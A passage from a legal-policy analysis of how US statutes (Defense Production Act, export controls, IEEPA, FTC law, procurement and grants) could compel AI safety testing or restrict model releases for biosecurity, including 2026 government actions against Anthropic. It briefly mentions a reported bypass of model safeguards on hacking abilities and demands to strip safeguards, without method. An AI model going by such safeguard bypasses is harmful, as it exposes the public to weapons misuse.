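His best argument is that the Act's purpose is to address one specific risk, that American industry will be unable to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. AI was not in short supply, and a reporting requirement would, if anything, discourage companies from producing more of it. LawAI rejects the simplified version of this argument, that the Act is about production and not restriction. A duty to report does not prevent sales, and section 705 does not mention shortages.

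However, the section only lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate" to "the enforcement or administration of this Act". Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, reads this to mean that the information must help with something the government does under the Act itself, not just be useful to the government. Mehra suspects that the real purpose of the reports was to prepare for future AI regulation, which would not count on that reading.

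The government had some answers. The order's stated aim was "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which is at least phrased as a supply problem. If the Pentagon is going to depend on a model, it has reason to ask whether a foreign government could steal or tamper with the weights. Section 705 also expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which could cover the security reports.

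Connecting the biological test results to the Act takes a longer argument. Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense", which covered only military and atomic energy programs in 1950. It added emergency preparedness in 1994, and later the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes systems vital to public health. An engineered epidemic would fall within that definition, but the government would still have to explain how it would use the test results under the Act.

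Its best argument might have been the Act's use during the pandemic. The Pentagon used Title III in April 2020 to spend $133 million on N95 mask production, and in May it spent another $138 million on vaccine supplies. If AI models are making an engineered outbreak more likely, officials need to know early because masks and vaccines take time to produce. Mehra accepts that the Act can fund capacity for future emergencies. A judge might still doubt that planning mask production justifies demanding confidential test results from an AI company.

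Mehra takes her test for a lawful order from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*. In that case, a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Bill Clinton had issued under a procurement statute, and the court required a clear "nexus" between the order and the statute's purposes. Mehra therefore concludes that an AI order under the Defense Production Act should be linked to defense capabilities, aim at specific and identifiable threats, and meet tangible defense needs.

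One of her examples of a lawful order would require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks, which is a far heavier burden than reporting test results. She also thinks courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities because of foreign threats. So she seems to object less to how much Biden asked of companies than to his reasons, which she describes as vague concerns about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias. But Biden's order raised such concerns mainly in its general opening sections, while section 4.2 was about models that could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

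If Mehra is right about the test, a narrower order might have a decent chance of holding up. It could request information only about biological weapons capabilities and explain how that information would guide purchases under Title III. She would probably object that the threat was still speculative, and the government would have to respond with evidence from actual models.

No court ever ruled on whether the reporting duty was lawful, and its revocation left developers nothing to challenge. A year without a ruling against the duty is weak evidence that it was lawful, since a developer already running the tests may have found it cheaper to report than to sue. If a later president revived the duty, a court would have to decide for the first time whether section 705 covers the dangers of a product as well as an industry's capacity, and whether the government can require reports indefinitely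 or make a company run a new test. The requirement to report on security would probably survive. The requirement to report biological test results is less certain to survive, and an order to run new tests would be the most likely to be struck down.

### Could Title I become a licensing system?

A president who wanted to control models, not just learn about them, would use Title I. It lets the government attach a priority rating to a contract, which the supplier must fill before unrated orders. Contracts rated DX come before those rated DO. Title I also lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

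LawAI sketched two ways to turn these powers into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met safety requirements written by the Commerce Department, or it could order companies that failed those requirements to prioritize other work over training dangerous models. LawAI called this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and thought a president was unlikely to try it.

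According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can ration a material only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet these conditions in some years. But the government would be using the shortage as a pretext to enforce safety rules, and a court could well ask what those rules had to do with the shortage.

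Chip rationing would also miss many of the models that matter for biosecurity. A biological design tool at the order's lower threshold needs a thousandth of the computing power of a model at the higher threshold, so its makers could probably use chips they already had. A large developer that had finished training before the rationing began could probably also rely on its existing chips.

Neither of LawAI's routes directly controls the release of a finished model. The government could argue that access to a model is a "service", which the president may allocate on any conditions he likes, including a license. The statute's words could be read that way, but "allocate" normally means to divide something up, and an order banning all use of a model doesn't do that. The major questions doctrine would make a court even more reluctant to read "allocate" as authorizing a licensing system.

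The history doesn't help the government either. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government used the power in the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Presidents have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. Baker described the power's broad language as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

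Accounts differ on how the government used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader Title I powers to redirect medical supplies, while LawAI says that Biden never used the allocation power and that the government kept to its traditional purpose of stimulating production. On either account, officials were trying to get more masks, vaccines and ventilators to the people who needed them, so the pandemic offers no precedent for keeping a plentiful product off the market because it is dangerous.

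### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to testing Title I on a frontier developer in February 2026. Its contract with Anthropic included the company's usage restrictions, which barred using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

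Rozenshtein wrote the next day that the legal answer depended on whether Hegseth wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions or wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

If the government wanted only the restrictions removed, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service, and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Commerce Department regulations give Anthropic some protection, because a supplier can normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But the same regulations let the department direct otherwise, so the government could remove that protection. Rozenshtein thought the broad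 wording on allocation arguably favored the government, though he quoted Bullock's view that neither side had "a slam dunk".

Forced retraining would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Federal emergency officials have long claimed that the Act lets them force companies to accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly. One textual argument for the government is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item.

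Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on an old procedural statute that fills gaps in courts' powers, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position. Anthropic could also have argued that its training decisions are expression protected by the First Amendment, but the courts have not settled that question.

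The Pentagon wanted a developer to remove restrictions, which matters for anyone who hopes to use Title I for biosecurity. If a court held that the government can order a company to retrain a model, one president could use the ruling to require the model to refuse to help with pathogens, and the next could use it to have that refusal removed.

A victory for Hegseth also probably wouldn't have helped a later president restrict what the public can use. A priority contract gets the government a product but doesn't control what the company sells to everyone else. The Pentagon could use one to buy a version of Claude with extra biological safeguards, but the public version would stay the same. To change that version, a president would have to rely on the allocation power, despite its difficulties as a basis for licensing.

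The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. But Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the military couldn't do without the company's model.

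### Agreements under section 708

Section 708 may be the easiest part of the Act to use for AI safety, though it can't force anyone to act. It lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that support national defense, and it gives participants a defense against antitrust suits over actions taken under an agreement he has approved. Competitors who agree to delay a product or share technical information would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law.

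LawAI suggests that AI developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, follow common safety standards, or even pause larger training runs or agree on their pace. It calls the possible result a "pseudo-licensing regime". For biosecurity, one developer could warn the others about a method that gets past the safeguards on pathogen questions, and they could agree not to release a model that failed a shared test.

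In June 2026 Trump used the Act to let munitions companies work together in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the arrangement had taken nine months to prepare, which is a long time in AI development. Like any voluntary commitment, a similar agreement among AI developers wouldn't bind a company that declined to join.

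### When the powers run out

Most of the Act expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress used to renew it for years at a time, but since 2025 has done so for only a few months at a time.

| Action by Congress | Powers last until |
|---|---|
| Renewal passed in 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| No renewal in time | Lapse from October 1 to November 12, 2025 |
| Extension signed November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
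| Further extension in early 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
| Extension signed September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| H.R. 7688, not yet law | September 30, 2031 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records the act's extension to January 2026, and its *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) gives the date Trump signed the extension. The act had by then been lapsed for six weeks. If Biden's reporting duty had still been in force, developers could have argued that they did not have to report anything during that time.

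The Act's current expiry date comes from the stopgap funding law of September 2026. Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" in the Act's sunset clause with "December 11, 2026". The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) confirms that Trump signed it on September 2. The stopgap funding also runs to December 11, but Congress set the Act's date in a separate clause, so a later bill that funded the government without such a clause would not extend the Act.

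By early December, Congress had not passed another extension. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported at the end of November that another stopgap funding bill appeared inevitable but lawmakers had not agreed on one. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a law firm's note dated December 3, says the White House had asked for one lasting until March 31. That bill would quite likely extend the Act, as the September stopgap did. The administration still wants the Act's powers. In October, Trump used Title III to direct the Pentagon to expand oil production and refining, according to the National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA* (2026).

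If Congress misses the deadline, the powers that could bind an AI developer will lapse, including section 705 and Title I. Section 708 will remain because the sunset clause does not cover it, so the government could still protect developers that chose to cooperate. But it could not use the Act to demand test results from a developer that refused.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the Act for five years, ending the run of short extensions. Its sponsors introduced it on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth met Amodei. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August 13.

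The bill would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he has declared, or a public health emergency determined by the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Hegseth would have faced an extra step, though a small one, because the president decides for himself whether to declare a national emergency. The bill would also emphasize public health events more in the definition of national defense, which would strengthen the argument that the Act covers biological risks from AI. It would not settle whether section 705 covers the results of safety tests. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

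## Export controls, emergency powers and consumer protection law

If the Defense Production Act lapses, the government will still have powers over exports, foreign threats and dishonest business practices. Most apply only if a foreign country or customer is involved, which limits their use against a model that an American company releases to Americans. The government has gone furthest with export controls. In June 2026 it used them against Anthropic, and the company switched off two models for all customers.

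### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. As LawAI explains, an exporter can come to need a license in three main ways:

- The item is on the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries.
- The exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that the item will contribute to a forbidden use, such as making biological weapons.
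- The bureau sends the exporter an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular kind of transaction needs a license.

A letter takes effect at once, without notice and comment. The bureau sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022, requiring it to get a license to sell certain chips to China and Russia.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, export regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

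For AI, the bureau has mostly controlled chips. After it restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed and sold slightly weaker versions. The bureau banned those a year later and waived the usual 30-day wait. An administration can loosen these controls just as easily. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Chip controls also don't stop an American developer from buying chips for a data center in Texas.

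### Model weights and published software

Export controls fit model weights fairly well, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. In January 2025, under President Biden, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added certain closed weights (those the developer has not published) to the control list. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal rescission to November 19, 2026. The bureau removed the entry for weights and a related rule on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The bureau could still send a letter about one company's weights.

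The regulations generally do not cover software that a developer has "published", meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. This exclusion helps the government avoid First Amendment problems. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software, because the rules restrained speech before it took place. In 2024 LawAI asked whether the bureau could tell a developer that its model would help terrorists make biological weapons, and forbid the developer to publish the model. LawAI thought the government might have a better argument for weights than for other software, because weights are instructions for a computer that no human can read, but it considered the law very uncertain.

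This exclusion works oddly for biosecurity, because a university group can generally post a biological design tool for anyone to download without a license, while a company that guards its weights and sells access may need one.

The regulations also bar American individuals and companies from "supporting" the design or production of biological weapons without a license. LawAI reads "support" as covering any service that the provider knows may assist such work. Because this rule controls conduct, a developer might not escape it by publishing the model. The bureau can also send letters under this rule. The government would have a much better case if it could name the user, because otherwise a court would have to accept that releasing a general-purpose model to millions of people supports a weapons project that nobody has identified.

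### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the government had reportedly heard of a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' hacking abilities.

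Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that a cloud service signs people up by email address without asking their nationality, and that users can easily disguise their location. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

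On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The letter's legal basis was weak in two ways. Mayer Brown reports that the letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter covered all foreigners worldwide, although the regulation is tied to particular countries. The department has often sent letters about particular foreign buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

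The more serious problem is that using a model may not count as receiving an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. A company exports technology to someone inside the country by "releasing" it, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user gets answers without seeing the weights or the code. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Those opinions are still on the bureau's website.

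The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. But Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

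Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This could suit biology better than the letter's theory, since some laboratory equipment is already on the control list, but it would justify controls only on those answers, not on the whole model. Writing in Lawfare, Rozenshtein still found the legal framework "at least facially plausible", and more plausible than the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

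A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the letter exceeded the department's statutory authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

The letter shows that the government can get a model withdrawn within hours, whether or not it would win in court. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic did not check citizenship when users signed up. A developer that did check could have obeyed the letter and kept serving Americans, so an export control is not a dependable way to stop a release inside the United States.

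### Renting chips from abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could apparently rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia. The bureau restricted such rentals with an interim final rule, which binds companies before the public has commented on it. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and comments are open until January 19, 2027.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These companies, or their parent companies, have headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign data center that already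 has the chips also needs permission if it starts renting them out above the limit. Exporters have to look into their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the bureau expects them to keep records of how each data center checks who owns the companies it serves.

The bureau may have trouble defending this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the power to regulate that service. Congress has not passed the act, and a court could count that against the bureau.

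The bureau's best defense is that the rule controls the chips, not the rental. It already has power over where the chips go and what people use them for, and the rule treats a change to a forbidden use as a new transfer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau also claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. If so, it is unclear why the bureau wanted a new statute, though it may have wanted to remove any doubt.

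The limit restricts large general-purpose models much more than biological ones. Suppose each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run achieves 40 percent of that. Then 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's reporting order. They would need about four days to perform 10^23, the order's threshold for biological models. A Chinese company could therefore train a powerful biological design tool on rented chips without crossing the limit.

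### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA, the emergency statute in the tariff case, lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. Biden's 2023 order applied it to the foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The order relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

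In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. According to LawAI, the rule would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records about them and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have to report any deal with a foreign entity that could result in the training of an advanced model usable for malicious cyber activity. LawAI found the proposal much less controversial than the reports required under the Defense Production Act, perhaps because IEEPA is meant for foreign transactions.

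The rule was only a proposal, so it bound nobody, and it was about cyberattacks. Its identity checks would cover a foreign group that wanted to train a model on virus genomes, but the cloud company might not have to report the training run. A president who wanted those reports could declare a separate emergency over biological weapons.

IEEPA might also affect the release of a model. LawAI suggests the government could use it to require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to follow safety rules before selling to Americans. The tariff decision doesn't rule this out, because an evaluation is not a tax.

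However, the emergency must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and even then the president can only regulate dealings that have a foreign element. A foreign terrorist group that wants a pathogen would probably justify an emergency, but the statute would still not cover the sale of an American chatbot subscription to an American student, whatever the student planned to do with it.

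Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict personal communications and "informational materials", such as books and films. Courts could rule either way on whether this exception covers a model's weights and on whether it covers a chatbot's answers. Like a book, weights exist before the developer sends them abroad, but people can't read them. A chatbot's answer is readable text, but the chatbot writes it on request, and Harvard Law Review describes the exception in the Treasury Department's sanctions rules as one for preexisting materials. According to Harvard Law Review, the exception is one reason IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the Anthropic letter than the export rules were.

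### Safety promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It applies even when there is no foreign party or emergency, so it plainly covers an American company that sells a model to Americans.

Suppose a developer publishes a policy stating that it tests every model for the ability to help with biological weapons and will not release any that fail. After a competitor announces a new product, the developer rushes out a model without testing it. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that the company made a claim that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material, meaning roughly that it mattered to the consumer's choice. The policy is a claim, and releasing the untested model made it false. Materiality would be harder to prove, because someone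 who wanted help with homework probably didn't choose the chatbot for its pathogen safeguards, though a university that bought it for its biology laboratories might have.

The FTC has already brought cases over false claims about AI. In August 2023, it accused a company called Automators of exaggerating how well its AI tools worked. A false claim about safety tests could lead to the same kind of case, provided the company had promised something specific, because a promise to "take appropriate steps" is almost impossible to break.

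LawAI points to the FTC's data security cases as a model for what could follow. Most ended in settlements that required the company to adopt particular security practices and accept outside audits. In several, the company had to delete AI models it had built with illegally collected data. A developer that breaks a promise can therefore end up with detailed new legal duties.

But the law against deception does not require anyone to make the promise, and a company that regrets its policy can generally drop it for future models if it says so openly. Strict enforcement could backfire, because it would fall on the developers that had promised most, and their lawyers would advise them to promise less.

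The ban on unfair practices could apply even to a company that made no promises. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An epidemic would easily meet the first two conditions. LawAI notes that the FTC can act before the harm happens, and can sometimes pursue a company whose product criminals foreseeably misuse. The last condition is harder to meet, because a court would have to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the model's everyday benefits to millions of people. Commentators cited by LawAI call section 5 an "awkward tool" for weapons risks. If the FTC tried to base a licensing system on the word "unfair", it would also face a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

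The FTC can also use section 6(b) to make companies hand over confidential information for a study of their industry without accusing them of anything. If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the FTC might still be able to get the results of tests that developers had already run.

### Foreign investment and rarely used statutes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments in American businesses and can recommend that the president block them. Since 2018 it has been able to review even small stakes in companies that develop critical technology. LawAI counted six deals that presidents had blocked on the committee's advice between 2012 and 2024. All six involved Chinese buyers, and three targeted semiconductor companies. The committee can keep a hostile government from buying into a frontier developer, but its authority doesn't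 cover what an American-owned developer trains or releases.

In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. LawAI thinks this wording might arguably cover most of the computers in a data center, so a president could try to use it to halt a training run or shut down a model. But LawAI also says that no president has ever used the section and that a court would probably be reluctant to treat a server as a navigational aid.

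The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act seems more relevant to AI biosecurity. It criminalizes knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization develop a biological weapon, and it lets the government sue to stop conduct that the act prohibits. But a developer that releases a model to the public usually doesn't know that a particular group will use it to develop a weapon. LawAI found no precedent for such a suit over a technology with legitimate uses. It also considered nuclear secrecy law, copyright and the rules on dangerous pathogens, and thought the government was unlikely to base a licensing system on any of them.

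### Could the partial powers add up?

LawAI's short answer on full licensing was "no", but a government worried about biological weapons might only need to know what the most capable models can do and be able to delay the few that are dangerous.

The best argument against LawAI's answer is that a large commercial developer can't avoid all of these powers at once, because it sells abroad, employs foreign engineers and usually publishes a safety policy. The government could collect test results under the Defense Production Act, hold the developer to its promises through the FTC, and threaten an export letter if it released a model that failed the tests. Events in June 2026 support this argument. The letter to Anthropic took two of the world's most capable models off the market in an evening, without any new statute. On June 26, according to Mayer Brown, another developer released new models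 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. That company may have had other reasons to agree, but the letter to Anthropic probably added pressure.

| What the government would want | Closest existing power | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests already run | Defense Production Act or FTC study | Developers that run no tests |
| A new test before release | FTC, if the developer promised one | Developers that promised nothing |
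| A delay of release in the United States | Export letter, indirectly | Published models, and developers that can screen out foreigners |
| Control over weights sent abroad | Export license | Published weights |
| Limits on foreign training | Chip and remote-access controls | Training runs small enough for a design tool |

The export rules, IEEPA, foreign investment review and the law against deception would probably not apply to a developer that publishes its weights, makes no promises, has no foreign investors and releases a dangerous model to Americans. The FTC's unfairness power might cover that developer, but no court has tested it in a similar case. Citing several statutes at once would not help the government much in court. It would have to show that each step was authorized by the particular statute cited for it, and judges would be more suspicious if the steps together looked like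 the licensing system that Congress never passed.

So LawAI's answer still looks right, although the Anthropic letter suggests that the government can do more in practice than one might expect from the 2024 memo. For a few large companies that sell access to closed models worldwide, the combined powers might cover much of the need, at least as an emergency brake. But they would not set a standard for those companies to meet before release, and they would do little about published models or the biological design tools that universities give away. However, many of those university groups depend on federal research grants, to which the government can attach conditions.

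## Contracts, grants and voluntary agreements

A university group that takes a federal research grant accepts its conditions, and a company that sells to the government accepts the terms of the contract. Officials can use these agreements to get safety tests from groups they have no power to command. They can also ask for voluntary cooperation, as the White House often did during 2026. Anthropic refused one government demand and is still in court over what followed.

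### Conditions on grants

For anyone who takes the money, a grant condition can be about as binding as a regulation. For example, an agency could pay a laboratory to build a biological design tool on condition that the laboratory tests the tool for dangerous uses before posting it online. If the laboratory broke the condition, the agency could stop the payments and try to bar it from future grants. A laboratory that knowingly hid the breach while claiming the money could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

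A laboratory that relies on private donations can ignore federal grant conditions, and so can a university that turns down the grant, though few research universities could afford to give up federal money altogether. Grant conditions can also put pressure on companies that receive no grants. Federal officials designed their synthesis-screening policy to do this by limiting which DNA suppliers grant recipients may use.

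An agency can attach a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it and the condition is constitutional. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the program. A condition on tools that a university builds with the grant would therefore be safer in court than a condition on every tool it publishes.

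### The government as a customer

The main procurement statute, passed in 1949, lets the president set the policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing, and presidents have interpreted this power broadly. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter barred companies from large federal contracts unless they certified that they followed his supposedly voluntary limits on wages and prices. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order the next year. It found that the order was closely enough connected to saving the government money, and it noted that nobody has a right to a government contract. The same court later blocked President Clinton's order in *Reich*, the case Mehra relied on, because that order conflicted with federal labor law, and a president can't use contracts to get around another statute.

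The vaccine mandate for federal contractors tested how far this power goes. In September 2021 President Biden issued an order that led agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination in their contracts. Contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, and the requirement covered even those who worked from home. The administration argued that healthier workers would miss fewer days, so the government would get its work done more cheaply and reliably.

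Appeals courts in New Orleans, Cincinnati and Atlanta ruled against the mandate. The Cincinnati court thought the statute was about how efficiently the government buys things, not how productive its suppliers' employees are. The New Orleans court worried that, on the administration's reasoning, a president could order contractors' employees to lose weight. The appeals court in California upheld the mandate but later vacated that ruling. Biden ended the mandate in May 2023, and the Supreme Court never decided whether it was lawful. Appeals courts later disagreed again over his $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers, so the limits of the president's power under the statute are still unsettled.

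Suppose a president told agencies to buy AI models only from developers that test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The order would have a strong legal basis for the models the government buys, because a customer can insist on a safe product. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" likewise sets standards for the language models that agencies buy. A condition on models that the developer sells only to the public looks more like the vaccine mandate. But developers often sell the government and the public versions of the same underlying model, so testing one largely means testing the other. That would give the government a better argument than it had for requiring people who worked from home to be vaccinated.

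The rule would probably take time. Under another statute, a procurement policy that significantly affects outsiders generally cannot take effect until 60 days after it is published for comment, although officials can waive the delay in an emergency. A developer could also refuse to sell to the government, and might do so if it disliked the rule and earned most of its money from private customers.

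### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It began under Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute said it would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on their risks and suggest safety improvements. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, in areas including biology. In May 2026 several other companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

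These agreements don't set a standard that a model must meet. If CAISI found that a model gave useful help with a pathogen, the developer would decide whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. A developer also faces no legal penalty for leaving. The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually record what both sides intend rather than legally enforceable promises. A developer that withdrew would lose the advice of government scientists, some of whom may know classified details about biological weapons that it can't learn elsewhere. It might also look as if it had something to hide. The government would lose early access to the developer's next model, and would have to wait for the release or look for a statute that compels disclosure.

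### The June 2026 order

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a separate voluntary program run by other agencies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign a draft, then canceled after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he had postponed the order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Yet the draft that its opponents stopped would also have made participation voluntary, and like the final order it ruled out mandatory licensing.

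The program applies to a "covered frontier model". Trump told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for coverage. The text in the Federal Register contains no computing threshold or list of dangerous abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency, not a civilian standards body. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret threshold with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but outsiders can't work this out themselves.

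Biological ability doesn't count toward the threshold. A model that could coach a novice through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, and neither would almost any biological design tool. This matters less for the largest general-purpose models, which tend to be good at both biology and hacking. Once officials had obtained such a model because of its hacking ability, they could perhaps test its biological ability too. But the order lets the parties restrict how the government uses a model, so a developer could presumably object to those tests.

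Developers can offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Because 30 days is only a maximum, a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the rejected draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The trusted partners, whom the government helps select, get the model before the public does, so officials may see it well over a month before public release. News reports commonly describe the period as 30 days before release, which wrongly implies that it ends at public release.

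Under the order's disclaimer, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot treat the order as a source of licensing power, but another clause expressly preserves the powers they already have. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export letter ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The unpublished framework

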